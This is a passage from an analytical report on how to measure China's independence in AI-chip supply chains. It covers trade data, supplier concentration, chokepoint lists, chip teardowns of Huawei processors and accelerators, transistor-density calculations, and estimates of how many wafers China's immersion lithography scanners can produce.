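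The same commentary finds 158 strategic categories in which China still relied on the United States for more than 30% of its imports. Its examples are mostly aircraft parts and jet engines. Chipmaking equipment would probably fall below that threshold, even though American leverage is strongest there, because American toolmakers ship much of it from Singapore and Malaysia. Only about 5% of China's equipment imports in 2025 came directly from the United States, but these companies' sales in China, including some servicing, equalled almost half the value of all its equipment imports. Customs records show where a machine was made, but American export rules can also cover machines made abroad, based on the company that makes them and its technology.

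Customs codes are also too coarse for chips. Six digits is the finest level that all countries share, and at that level code 8486.20 covers scanners, etchers, furnaces and every other machine for making chips on wafers. China's own longer codes separate some types of machine but do not identify the process node a machine serves. No code could do this for lithography, because factories use the same immersion scanner for 28 nm chips with one exposure per layer and for 7 nm chips with several. Similarly, HBM shares code 8542.32 with the ordinary memory in phones.

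Trade data miss some of the most important dependence. China has never been able to import an EUV scanner and does not make one for sale, so its import share for EUV scanners is undefined, because both its imports and its total purchases are zero. Trade data also omit smuggled goods. An index built from legal imports in 2026 would show China as almost independent in HBM, because the United States had banned the sales. Yet Epoch AI estimates that about a third of that year's Ascend chips contain foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled.

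### Suppliers of suppliers

Tracing inputs back through the supply chain can expose dependence that import figures miss. Akimitsu argues, citing research by the economists Richard Baldwin and Rebecca Freeman, that measured exposure to foreign shocks understates true exposure because links further up the chain are hidden. For example, China's domestic immersion scanner has a Chinese maker, so its sale to SMIC adds nothing to SMIC's direct imports, but Tom's Hardware reports that some of its critical parts come from Japan.

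Input-output tables could in principle trace a country's reliance on foreign suppliers, but they have two weaknesses for chips. Statisticians usually treat the purchase of a machine as investment, not as an input to production, so a standard calculation of reliance on foreign inputs includes photoresist and gases but leaves out the lithography scanner. The tables also group products into very broad industries. The OECD's international tables put chips in one industry with computers, phones and optical instruments, so the figure for that industry is of little use for assessing AI accelerators.

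A map of individual companies avoids the second weakness. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) built one automatically in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. Starting with 36 developers of AI models, they searched Google for each one in every month from November 2022 and used a language model to extract relationships from the pages they found. More than 13,000 documents produced a network of about 9,700 organizations, with arrows running from suppliers to the organizations they supply. Unlike a list of direct suppliers, the network can reveal a company that supplies many others indirectly.

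Suppose the invented country's resist makers, and those in B and C, all buy an ingredient from A. The HHI of 3,800 counts A, B and C as separate suppliers. A company map would show that A can interrupt the entire resist supply, including the 40% made domestically.

The Cen map is not yet a good guide to Chinese hardware. Cen and colleagues warn that public documents omit private deals and that coverage is densest around the large model developers. Only six of the 36 starting companies are Chinese, and the most common sources are mainly English-language business and technology sites. Sanctioned firms also have little reason to announce who supplies them. Even a complete map would need to show, for each arrow, how much is supplied and how long the buyer would need to replace that supply.

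### Lists of chokepoints

Experts can estimate that replacement time directly. In 2018, when American sanctions nearly shut down the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, the state-run newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* published a series on 35 imported technologies whose loss would disrupt Chinese industry. CSET's *Summary of Chokepoints* lists them in order of publication, starting with lithography machines and microchips. The list also includes design software and high-end photoresists, but most of the items are unrelated to chips, such as aviation-grade steel, underwater connectors and the main bearings of tunnel-boring machines.

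The list of 35 "chokepoint" technologies identifies bottlenecks that trade statistics would hide, but it does not rank them or say how large each gap is. It is also dated, with no separate entry for HBM or advanced packaging, although Epoch AI regards HBM as Huawei's scarcest part in 2026. At least one expert behind the list also had a commercial interest in the subject. *Key Details of the 35 "Chokepoint" Technologies*, an appendix that records the leading foreign suppliers and Chinese developers for each item, names He Rongming, the general manager of the Chinese toolmaker SMEE, as the newspaper's expert on lithography. SMEE would gain from a national effort to replace ASML's machines.

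CSET's main finding from the series was that Chinese companies often bought foreign components because they trusted them more than untested or inferior domestic ones, and that university breakthroughs frequently never became products. A high import share can therefore reflect buyers' preferences as well as a missing capability. If supply is cut off, buyers can change their preferences within a purchasing cycle, but a missing capability may take a decade to build.

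In September 2026, news reports suggested that China had closed many of its chokepoints. TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* traces the claim, through the South China Morning Post, to Morgan Stanley, which sorted 229 stock listings on Shanghai's Star Market between 2022 and 2026. Morgan Stanley found that about one in five of the companies that listed in 2026 were working on a chokepoint, up from fewer than one in ten in 2022. Of the 21 such companies it identified in 2026, 19 were closely tied to the semiconductor supply chain.

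The figures count companies that raised money to work on a problem. They do not measure whether the companies' products work, who buys them or what share of demand they could meet. These companies' share of listings could also rise because fewer companies of other kinds went public. The figures are fair evidence that investors and entrepreneurs have moved into these fields, but TechRadar goes much too far in concluding that China could probably now do without American hardware.

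A real score needs a target and a result for each item. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, came closer to this in its assessment of Made in China 2025, Beijing's industrial plan from 2015. It found that China had broadly met its goals in only about half of the focus sectors. Results for the chip entries on the 2018 list are similarly mixed. Huawei made real progress on the software item by designing the Kirin 9030 after losing access to Western software. Lithography, the first item, is still unresolved because SMIC is only testing a domestic scanner.

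Chinese experts have also begun to list areas where other countries depend on China. The Star's *China team drafts ‘comprehensive’ sanctions list targeting US, allies on 63 tech* (2026) describes a proposal by Chinese scientists to restrict exports in 63 fields where China's technology is sensitive or globally competitive.

Companies and governments also use risk matrices, which plot the severity of each danger against another factor, such as the cost of dealing with it. Salkić, Fichtl and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Approach to Constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains*, automated one for a European industry alliance. Their system used a language model to extract risks and opportunities from the public documents of Intel, Infineon, Texas Instruments, Air Liquide and Siltronic. It scored each item by multiplying three weights, for category, recency and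 links to past events, then adjusted the scores for relevance to chipmaking and to Europe. The rankings correlated with those of human experts at 0.55 for risks and 0.72 for opportunities, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

Trade restrictions ranked as the dominant risk across the five companies, which is plausible but partly reflects the scoring. Salkić and colleagues gave geopolitical risks a category weight of 1.4 and reputational risks 0.8, so a geopolitical item scored 75% higher than an otherwise identical reputational one. The system also measures what companies choose to disclose in their annual reports, so it misses dependences they don't know about, such as a shared supplier three steps back in the supply chain.

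### The United States on the same scale

The United States does badly on several of these indices. Taiwan makes 92% of leading-edge logic chips, South Korean companies supply about 79% of HBM, and the Netherlands supplies every EUV scanner. Akimitsu takes the Taiwanese figure from research published in 2021, and TSMC has since begun making advanced chips in Arizona, so the current share is probably somewhat lower. But Nvidia still gets most of its logic dies from Taiwan, while Huawei increasingly gets its dies from SMIC. China is therefore becoming more independent than the United States as measured by the import share of logic dies.

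The United States depends heavily on foreign suppliers because its companies can buy from the best supplier at each step. China depends less on them for logic chips, partly because its companies can't do the same, and its output is still far smaller. By Epoch AI's 2026 estimates, Nvidia's accelerators have 26 times as much total computing power as Huawei's.

American dependence on China is smaller by value. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*, reports that China supplies just over 5% of American chipmakers' equipment and materials but has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking needs. The 90% probably refers to refining, since Akimitsu puts China's share at 69% of rare-earth mining and 90% of processing. China's shares of mining and processing can matter more than the 5%, because a rare-earth compound costs little and a factory may have no quick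 substitute for it. Akimitsu also finds that known mineral reserves are more evenly spread than refineries, so other countries could reduce this dependence by building refineries.

The HHI of world supply is the same for every buyer, so it doesn't measure whether suppliers are friendly to a particular country. An American company can choose among three HBM makers, two of them in an allied country. In December 2024, a single set of American rules restricted HBM sales to China from all three. If suppliers that one government can stop are counted as a single supplier, China's HHI for HBM rises from 4,174 to 10,000.

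Another correction is to multiply each supplier's share by the chance of losing that supplier. In the invented country, suppose A and B are allies with a 5% chance of stopping supply and C is a rival with a 50% chance. The expected loss is 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 50 = 14% of imports, and most of it comes from C, the smallest supplier. However, somebody has to guess the probabilities, and they have to include more than politics, because an earthquake or a blockade could stop shipments from Taiwan however friendly its government is.

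### Inputs that can be replaced

Market share is a poor measure of how easily an input can be replaced. Dallas (2024) argues that policymakers who judge American power by market share risk becoming overconfident. The paper argues that control over design software and equipment is effective only if the supply chain is linear, with no other route to the product, and if China needs that product for its strategic goals. For example, half of the Ascend accelerators that Epoch AI expects for 2026 use a slower memory instead of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). These accelerators are worse, but HBM suppliers cannot prevent their production by withholding HBM, and no index of the HBM market includes them.

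A cut-off can also change the buyer's behaviour. The Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* argues that restricting a technology first of all gives people a reason to replace it, and cites Huawei, which replaced Qualcomm's processors with its own in the Mate 60 Pro phone. An index calculated the year before would have shown heavy dependence on Qualcomm without showing how soon it would end.

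However, SMIC made the replacement processor with ASML's scanners. Huawei's import share for phone processors fell, but part of its dependence had moved one step up the supply chain, to machines that trade figures for phone processors do not include.

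## What can taking a chip apart prove?

Trade statistics and company announcements rarely show which factory made the silicon inside a product. To find out, a laboratory can do a teardown, in which it buys a phone or an accelerator, opens the chips and compares the structures inside with those in chips from known factories. Most public findings about Chinese chips come from TechInsights, a research firm in Ottawa, and since June 2026 also from SemiAnalysis, another research firm, which published Ahmad and Wagner's study of the Kirin 9030.

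### From the label to the transistor

A teardown starts with the labels. A chip's package usually carries a part number and a date code for the year and week it was packaged, and the die inside has its own marks. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (SMIC 7nm N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Series Floorplan* (2026) lists the same code, Hi36D0-GFCV100, for both the package and the die of Huawei's phone processor. The package and die marks can differ, because the package carries the seller's brand. PhoneArena's *Teardown of Huawei's new Pura 70 Pro* reports that the flash memory in that phone came in a package from HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design unit, but that does not establish who made the memory dies.

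A chip's date code can settle a dispute about its origin. When Huawei launched its Qingyun L540 laptop in late 2023, observers speculated that SMIC had made its Kirin 9006C processor. TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* reports a package dated week 35 of 2020 and a die with the same wiring layers and process node as the Kirin 9000, which TSMC made. TSMC needed an American licence to supply Huawei after September 15, 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*. The chip was therefore packaged two to three weeks before the deadline and came from old stock.

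The next step is X-ray tomography, in which a computer combines X-ray images from many angles into a three-dimensional model of the unopened package. Ahmad and Wagner used it on memory marked as CXMT's in a 16-gigabyte Mate 80 Pro Max. The memory contained two stacks of four dies, so each die held 16 gigabits. CXMT's current process stores about 0.3 gigabits per square millimetre, which implies a die of about 53 mm². The measured dimensions were consistent with that size, which supports the label.

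Technicians then dissolve or grind away the package and photograph the die. The photograph shows the floorplan, meaning the position and size of each processor core and cache, but it is weak evidence of who made the die. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* reported on published photographs of Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator, which had fewer cores than the TSMC-made Ascend 910 and differed from it in other major ways. The article attributed the 910B to SMIC, but TechInsights later opened one and found a TSMC die. The photographs showed that Huawei had changed the design, but either foundry could have made the new one.

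To identify the factory, the laboratory must look at the transistors from the side. It cuts slices thin enough for a beam of electrons to pass through and images them in a transmission electron microscope. One cut crosses the fins, the upright ridges of silicon that carry the current, and another crosses the gates that switch the current on and off. Some of Ahmad and Wagner's images are only 321 nm wide, so it is easy to cut in the wrong place. One slice meant for the graphics processor had an odd pattern of three and five fins. X-ray spectroscopy, which identifies the chemical elements in a sample, showed that the slice came from a neighboring block of cache memory.

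### Matching a die to a factory

The images show three main dimensions. The gate pitch is the distance from one gate to the next, the cell height is the height of the rows of logic circuits, and the metal pitch is the distance between neighbouring wires in a given layer. Ahmad and Wagner compared the Kirin 9030 with a MediaTek phone chip made on TSMC's N6 process. The values for SMIC's previous process, N+2, can be calculated from the percentage changes Ahmad and Wagner report.

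| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 (Kirin 9030) | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Cell height | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Finest wires (layer M0) | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | 40 nm |
| Next layer (M1) | 42 nm | 38 nm | 57 nm |
| Next layer (M2) | 42 nm | 40 nm | 40 nm |
| Transistors per mm² | about 93 million | 113.4 million | 107.7 million |

A laboratory can identify the factory that made a chip from a combination of details, provided that it already has reference measurements from that factory. A single dimension is not enough. SMIC's N+3 and TSMC's N6 have the same gate pitch, for example, but SMIC fits three M1 wires into the space of two gates, while TSMC fits two. SMIC's fins are also taller and narrower.

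TechInsights had no reference measurements for N+3, and SMIC had published no roadmap that named the process. Observers had guessed that it was a 5 nm process, a 6 nm process or an improved N+2. TechInsights' measurements indicated that it was a scaled-down descendant of SMIC's 7 nm process, well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm chips. A year earlier, TechInsights had refuted a similar rumour about the Mate 70 Pro+, which some expected to contain a 5 nm chip. Fortune (2024) reported that the phone had a 7 nm chip from SMIC.

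A chip's manufacturing process may become a less reliable guide to which company made it. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC, at the government's direction, is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the Chinese foundry group Hua Hong. If Hua Hong copies them closely, a laboratory could identify the process and still not know whose factory made the chip.

### Working out the printing steps

The dimensions also show roughly how the factory printed each layer. An immersion scanner can print lines about 80 nm apart in one exposure. To go finer, the factory prints guide strips, coats their sides with a thin film and then removes the strips, leaving two walls of film for each one. This process, called self-aligned double patterning, can make lines as close as about 38–40 nm apart. Doing it twice leaves four walls per strip and can in principle halve that spacing.

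On N+3, the M1 and M2 wires are 38 and 40 nm apart, which is consistent with double patterning. The M0 wires are 32.5 nm apart, too close for double patterning, so Ahmad and Wagner infer quadruple patterning. The M0 wires also alternate between 21.5 and 24 nm in width, which can happen with quadruple patterning because the four walls form slightly differently.

The fins were harder to work out. Their spacing in the processor cores could have come from an unusual scheme with two sets of guide strips, 120 and 110 nm apart. But the cache memory has a more complicated fin pattern, and both patterns should share one grid, so Ahmad and Wagner looked for a scheme that explained both. Guide strips 128 nm apart, with that spacing divided by four, gave the observed 32 nm.

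None of this shows what wavelength of light was used to print the chip. Ahmad and Wagner can tell double from quadruple patterning, but they do not assign any layer to EUV. SMIC very likely made N+3 without EUV, but that conclusion depends heavily on the Dutch ban on EUV exports to China, which is not laboratory evidence.

TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructs the complete set of masks and the patterning method for each layer. This helps measure independence because the number of exposures per wafer determines how many wafers a given fleet of scanners can process. TechInsights sells the analysis to subscribers.

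### Why the finest wires mislead

The Kirin 9030's M0 pitch of 32.5 nm is about 10% tighter than the 36 nm in Panther Lake, which Intel makes on its newest process, 18A. But N+3 is 38% less dense than 18A's most compact cells, because density doesn't depend on the finest wires alone. If it did, it would rise with the inverse square of their pitch, and N+3 would be 23% denser than 18A. James (2026), in *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*, put both numbers in the headline, but a reader who remembers only the metal pitch will draw the wrong conclusion about density.

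Density depends on how much area a circuit takes up. The usual formula, named after the Intel engineer Mark Bohr, combines two standard circuits. One is a NAND gate, the simplest common logic gate, with four transistors. The other is a scan flip-flop, a larger circuit that stores one bit. The NAND gate counts for 60% and the flip-flop for 40%, as a rough picture of a real chip:

density = 0.6 × (4 ÷ NAND area) + 0.4 × (32 ÷ flip-flop area)

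Each circuit's area is its width times the cell height. Ahmad and Wagner's published densities fit a NAND gate three gate pitches wide and a flip-flop with 32 transistors that is 19 gate pitches wide. For N+3, the NAND gate covers 3 × 57 × 228 nm, or 0.0390 µm², which gives 102.6 million transistors per square millimetre. The flip-flop covers 19 × 57 × 228 nm, or 0.247 µm², which gives 129.6 million. The weighted average is

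0.6 × 102.6 + 0.4 × 129.6 = 113.4

The same calculation with N6's cell height of 240 nm gives 107.7.

The metal pitch does not appear in the formula, and it matters only if it lets the designer shrink the cell. SMIC used most of the gain from N+3's tighter pitch to fit five M0 wires between the power lines of each cell, where N6 and N+2 have four, so N+3's cells are only 5% shorter than N6's. Intel has moved the power wiring of 18A to the back of the chip, which leaves more room at the front and allows a looser pitch.

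The formula predicts that a circuit moved unchanged from N+2 to N+3 will shrink by 18%. Ahmad and Wagner found that the cache memory cells shrank by about 19% and that the mid-sized processor cores, whose design had hardly changed, shrank by about 22%. They attribute the cores' extra shrinkage to better layout. The agreement is good evidence that the dimensions are about right.

But the 5% lead over N6 is too small to be reliable. An error of 2.6% in both the gate pitch and the cell height would erase it, and some measurements in the same study are off by more than that. For example, the M2 wires on the N6 chip measured about 43 nm, but Ahmad and Wagner treat them as 40 nm because the wires they sampled were probably sparse. It is safer to call the two processes equally dense.

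Equal density does not make the chips equally good either, and a microscope can't measure their speed or power use. Ahmad and Wagner cite tests on running phones in which one of Apple's low-power cores did 20% more integer work than the Kirin 9030's fastest core while using 1 watt instead of 4.5. Part of that gap comes from Apple's newer TSMC process and part from the design of the core.

### The Ascend 910C

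The most important teardown for judging China's independence in AI chips is of Huawei's Ascend 910C. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported on October 3 that TechInsights had examined multiple samples. TSMC had made the logic dies, and Samsung and SK Hynix had made the memory, which was HBM2E, an older generation of HBM. The full Bloomberg text, reposted on a forum as *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*, adds that Samsung's and SK Hynix's parts were in two different samples. So an accelerator that Huawei designed and sold as a Chinese alternative to Nvidia's had Taiwanese logic and Korean memory, at least in the samples TechInsights opened.

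A year earlier TechInsights had found a TSMC die in the Ascend 910B, as Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reported. Huawei makes the 910C by packaging two 910B dies together, so the later finding was not a great surprise. How the dies had reached Huawei was harder to work out. heise online's *Surprise* listed three possibilities in 2024:

- Huawei was using dies that it had bought and stored before the 2020 cut-off.
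- TSMC was still making them, for Huawei directly or for a third party.
- SMIC had learned to copy TSMC's process more exactly than anybody expected.

More microscopy could help rule out a copy, because SMIC's 7 nm chips differ from TSMC's in measurable ways, but it could not distinguish between the other two explanations, because a die looks the same whoever ordered it. The Korea Times (2024) reported that TSMC had told the American government about a suspicious customer, but that nobody was certain whether the dies had come through that customer. The answer came from business records, which showed that an intermediary called Sophgo had ordered dies from TSMC without disclosing that it would resell them to Huawei. Huawei built up a stock of about 2.9 million dies.

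TSMC answered the 2025 findings by disputing how recent the dies were. In the statement that Notebookcheck quotes, the company said that the 910C appeared to contain the die that TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, "not with a more recently manufactured die or more advanced technology", and that it had since halted production and shipments. October 2024 is the date of the analysis, so the dies are older. TSMC was defending its compliance with export rules, so its reply is self-interested, but it is compatible with the teardown. TechInsights showed that Huawei was still using TSMC dies in 2025, while TSMC's statement was about whether it was still making them. A country can keep using foreign dies for years after the manufacturer stops making them.

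The memory makers gave similar answers. SK Hynix said it had ended all dealings with Huawei after the 2020 restrictions, and Samsung said it complied with American rules. Both companies introduced HBM2E years ago, so the parts may be old stock, but examining them does not prove this.

Sometimes a part is too new to have been stockpiled before a cutoff. The Samsung memory in the Mate 80 Pro comes from a process that entered volume production in 2022, two years after Huawei lost normal access to foreign chips, so Huawei must have obtained it after losing that access. The teardown does not show who sold it.

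### What leaves no trace in the chip

Many of the inputs that matter most for independence are not in the finished product. The factory strips off the photoresist after each printing step, and the process gases are gone too, so a microscope can't show whether they came from Japan or Shanghai. Ajinomoto's insulating film is an exception because it stays in the Kirin 9030's package. Spectroscopy can identify the metals in a wire but not the company that refined them.

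The machines that made the chip are just as hard to identify. ASML's immersion scanners and the Chinese scanner SMIC is testing use the same 193 nm light, and the patterns on the chip depend on the wavelength and the number of exposures, not the brand. If SMIC replaced every foreign scanner with an equally good Chinese one, a teardown of its chips would show the same thing.

A chip gives only hints about the software used to design it. Ahmad and Wagner found a single family of standard cells in the parts of the Kirin 9030 they examined, whereas TSMC's N6 offers a compact family and a fast one. They suggest the reason is that SMIC has fewer customers and China's design tools are more limited. Their explanation is plausible, but a designer with the best Western software could also have chosen one family.

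A teardown cannot reveal yield, because every chip on sale has passed its tests. A laboratory that buys ten working processors cannot tell whether the factory threw away one or thirty others to get them. Cost depends on yield, so any cost figure from a teardown is partly an estimate. TechInsights' *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis*, for example, offers customers the manufacturing cost of an earlier Ascend. The laboratory can measure the die area, which for a 140 mm² phone processor means about 449 dies on a wafer. If a finished wafer costs $10,000, each working die costs about $30 at a yield of 76% and about $74 at 30%, but the teardown would be identical in both cases.

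Volume is invisible too, so estimates of it have to come from shipments, factory capacity and the number of scanners.

KrASIA's *Huawei boosts ratio of Chinese parts in new smartphones to 60%* reports an attempt to turn a teardown into a single measure of independence. To calculate such a share, someone has to decide each part's nationality and how much weight to give it, and laboratory analysis doesn't settle either question. The share also excludes the machines that made the parts.

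### Few samples and old parts

A laboratory can prove that something exists with one sample. One TSMC die in one Ascend shows that Huawei obtained TSMC dies. Showing that something is absent, or estimating a share, takes far more samples. If 30% of Ascend 910Cs contained SMIC dies and the rest contained TSMC dies, three accelerators picked at random would all contain TSMC dies 34% of the time (0.7³), and a careless reader would conclude that SMIC made none. To be 95% confident that fewer than 10% contain SMIC dies, a laboratory would have to open 29 randomly chosen accelerators and find only TSMC dies.

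Laboratories usually open only a handful of samples, and they buy whatever is available, often from one seller and perhaps from one production batch. Huawei's phones show how this can mislead. KrASIA's report on the Pura 80 Pro described a switch from imported to Chinese DRAM. Ahmad and Wagner then found Samsung memory in a later phone, the Mate 80 Pro. Their Mate 80 Pro Max samples included both Samsung memory and memory from China's CXMT, so a laboratory that bought only one phone would have reported a single supplier.

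Sampling only part of a chip also limits what the measurements can prove. Ahmad and Wagner measured fins in a handful of cuts and advise readers to treat the absolute values as approximate. The differences between the two chips are more reliable because the same laboratory measured both in the same way.

Teardowns also describe past production, and the delay varies. The Kirin 9006C reached laboratories more than three years after its packaging date. The delay was much shorter for the Kirin 9030. One of Ahmad and Wagner's phones had memory packaged in week 45 of 2025, in early November. TechInsights announced the process on December 11, and Ahmad and Wagner published their density figure the following June. TechInsights (2025) said on August 25 that it had released its first analyses of the 910C to subscribers, almost six weeks before the press reported the findings.

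By then Huawei was already preparing the Ascend 950, which matters much more for current forecasts. No laboratory appears to have published a physical teardown of it by early December 2026. The closest substitute is *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026), which examines the architecture of the 950PR version and reports its computing and memory performance on small test programs. Such tests can check Huawei's specifications, but they can't show who made the logic dies or the memory.

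Samples may become harder to get. On October 9, 2025, six days after the news about the 910C, China put TechInsights on its unreliable entity list. According to Xinhua's *China adds 14 foreign entities to unreliable entity list* (2025), organizations and individuals in China may no longer do business with the firm or give it sensitive information. Phones are still easy to buy, and TechInsights published its Kirin 9030 findings two months later. But accelerators go mostly to Chinese companies, which now risk breaking the law if they supply one to TechInsights.

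### Who pays for the findings

Both laboratories sell their results. TechInsights publishes its conclusions but keeps most of the measurements for subscribers. Anyone can read that N+3 is "significantly less scaled" than commercial 5 nm processes, but they have to pay to learn by how much. A sales page for the Ascend 910C invites customers to ask about prices. Dramatic findings attract buyers, so a laboratory has little commercial reason to publicize dull ones.

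SemiAnalysis published far more of its numbers, but the article also launched the firm's teardown business. It criticized TechInsights for underinvesting, mentioned that TechInsights' owners were selling the company, and led with a comparison to Intel's metal pitch that it then called cherry-picked. These commercial interests probably affect which chips the firms choose and how they write headlines more than what they measure. Both firms concluded that SMIC made the Kirin 9030 on a 7 nm-class process short of 5 nm, and as competitors, each had good reason to point out the other's mistakes.

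### A phone chip without American parts

In September 2026 Huawei launched the Mate XT 2, a folding phone with a new processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro. Amir's *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made components* (2026) reports that Huawei claimed the chip had no American parts. Xinhua's *Huawei unveils high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026), the Chinese state media launch report, includes no such claim. 凤凰网's *华为Mate XT2亮出全自研核心芯片，日媒称已摆脱美国限制* (2026) traces the wording to Nikkei Asia, which had described the core chip as free of American supply restrictions. Huawei had said that it designed the main processor, graphics, AI and modem circuits itself. It had not disclosed the suppliers of all the phone's parts, so the 凤凰网 article warns against concluding that the whole phone contains nothing American.

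A teardown can test part of this. According to Bùi, in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, the video channel Geekerwan had a laboratory slice open Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro. The chip consists of two dies bonded face to face, the upper one made on SMIC's N+3 process and the lower one on N+2, although neither SMIC nor Huawei has confirmed this. Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, describes the lower die as mostly cache and input-output circuits.

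If the identification is right, the processor contains no American-made silicon. That is weak evidence of independence, because an Apple processor that TSMC makes in Taiwan contains none either, even though an American company designed it.

The teardown also helps to interpret Huawei's density figures. According to TechNode (2026), Huawei says that stacking raised density from 155 to 238 million transistors per square millimetre. The starting figure is 37% above the 113 million that Ahmad and Wagner calculated for N+3, so Huawei is probably counting differently. The higher figure counts the transistors in both layers but counts the area they share only once. If the dies are equally large, the average is 119 million per square millimetre of silicon, so the 54% gain took twice as much silicon. Ahmad and Wagner warned about this method of counting before the launch. They calculated that it would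 give 460 million for an AMD accelerator due in 2026, compared with the 295 million that Huawei plans for 2031.

To test the claim for the whole phone, a laboratory would have to identify every chip on the circuit board, including the small radio and power chips. Teardowns of Huawei's Mate 30 phones show why. The bank UBS and the Japanese teardown firm Fomalhaut found no American parts in the Mate 30, according to 9to5Google's *The Huawei Mate 30 does not contain any American-made parts* (2019). TechInsights then found chips from Qualcomm and Texas Instruments in the more expensive Mate 30 Pro 5G, as The Verge (2019) reported. Both findings could be correct, since they concerned different models.

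Even a perfect result for every chip would not show that the phone was safe from American pressure. TSMC made the Mate 30's processor in Taiwan, but the American rule of May 2020 still cut Huawei off from TSMC because its factories used American equipment.

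## How can independence in lithography be measured?

To measure independence in lithography, analysts have to count a country's scanners, work out how many wafers they can print, and judge whether the country could replace or maintain the machines on its own. A chip teardown isn't enough, because it can show roughly how many times a factory exposed a layer but not whose scanner it used.

Lithography depends more heavily on one company than any other step in chipmaking does. ASML is the only maker of EUV scanners. It also has 98.7% of the market for immersion scanners, according to the AI Futures Project's June 2026 study, *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

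Competing with ASML takes more than good optics. Raaijmakers (2026), in *Precision makes headlines, productivity wins markets*, points out that Nikon has never taken much of ASML's business, although Nikon's scanners are cheaper and at least as capable. A factory runs many scanners side by side, and layers printed on different scanners have to line up. Matching a new brand to an existing fleet takes years of calibration and software work. Immersion adds another difficulty, because the wafer moves quickly under a small puddle of water, and the water forms bubbles and leaves droplets that spoil the pattern. The first wafers from ASML's immersion prototypes had more than 30,000 defects, and the company needed years to fix the problem.

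### What multi-patterning costs

The finest line spacing that a scanner can print in one exposure depends on its light and its lens:

spacing = 2 × k × wavelength ÷ NA

NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. The factor *k* depends on the process and cannot go below 0.25. Immersion scanners have an NA of 1.35, so with *k* at 0.28 the limit is 80 nm. At the same *k*, the limit for an EUV scanner with an NA of 0.33 is 23 nm, though factories normally use a wider spacing.

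The finest wires on a 7 nm-class chip are about 40 nm apart, so a factory without EUV has to split the pattern. It can print and etch every other line, then print and etch the rest in the gaps. That takes two masks, two exposures and two etches, and the second pattern has to land within a few nanometres of its intended place, an accuracy called overlay. The self-aligned method that SMIC appears to use for the Kirin 9030's finest wires forms the lines with only one exposure, but it requires more deposition and etching, and usually further exposures to cut the lines to length. Machines other than the scanner therefore do some of the extra work of multi-patterning.

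Fedasiuk and Torres say that about a dozen critical layers of a 7 nm chip need double or quadruple exposure on immersion scanners. They cite an estimate that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's. A commercial foundry would struggle to sell wafers at that price, but a government that wants the chips can pay the difference. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) think ASML's NXT:1980 scanners can make 7 nm-class logic, and probably more advanced chips if somebody subsidizes the slower production and lower yield.

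### Rebuilding the "several million wafers" estimate

In April 2026 Fedasiuk and Torres estimated what China's recent scanner purchases could produce. ASML shipped 374 DUV scanners in 2024, of which 129 were immersion machines. Chinese buyers accounted for 70% of the sales, so they probably received about 90 of the immersion machines. The House Select Committee on the CCP also found that ASML sold most of its immersion scanners to China. Each machine can expose at least 275 wafers an hour, or 2.4 million passes a year running nonstop. The 90 machines could make 217 million passes a year, which Fedasiuk and Torres say could sustain "several million" 7 nm-class wafer starts.

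They do not show the last division. If each of the 80 lithography steps used an immersion scanner once, the result would be 2.7 million wafers a year.

The 2.4 million passes are a theoretical ceiling, as Fedasiuk and Torres say. Real scanners stop for maintenance and test wafers, wait for other machines, and slow down on layers that need careful alignment. A reasonable assumption for a well-run factory is that a scanner processes 190 wafers an hour for 80% of the year, which gives 1.33 million passes.

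Eighty immersion passes per wafer is too many, however, because older dry scanners can print the coarse layers. A dozen layers exposed two to four times each take 24 to 48 passes, and 40 is a reasonable central estimate if a few other layers need one immersion exposure each. At 40 passes, the result is 3.0 million wafers a year, so the two corrections roughly cancel.

| | Theoretical ceiling | Central case | Pessimistic case |
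|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers per hour, share of the year running | 275, 100% | 190, 80% | 130, 70% |
| Passes per scanner per year | 2.4 million | 1.33 million | 0.8 million |
| Immersion passes per wafer | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Wafers per scanner per month | 2,500 | 2,800 | 1,100 |
| Wafers per year from 90 scanners | 2.7 million | 3.0 million | 1.2 million |
| Scanners needed for 45,000 wafers a month | 18 | 16 | 41 |
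| Scanners needed for 60,000 wafers a month | 24 | 22 | 54 |

The share of the 90 machines that prints advanced logic matters much more. Memory makers and factories making older chips also need immersion scanners, and American and Dutch rules bar some models from named companies but not from the rest of China. No public record shows how the machines were divided. If a quarter went to 7 nm-class lines, those machines could print about 750,000 wafers a year in the central case, or 62,000 a month.

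### Counting the scanners already in China

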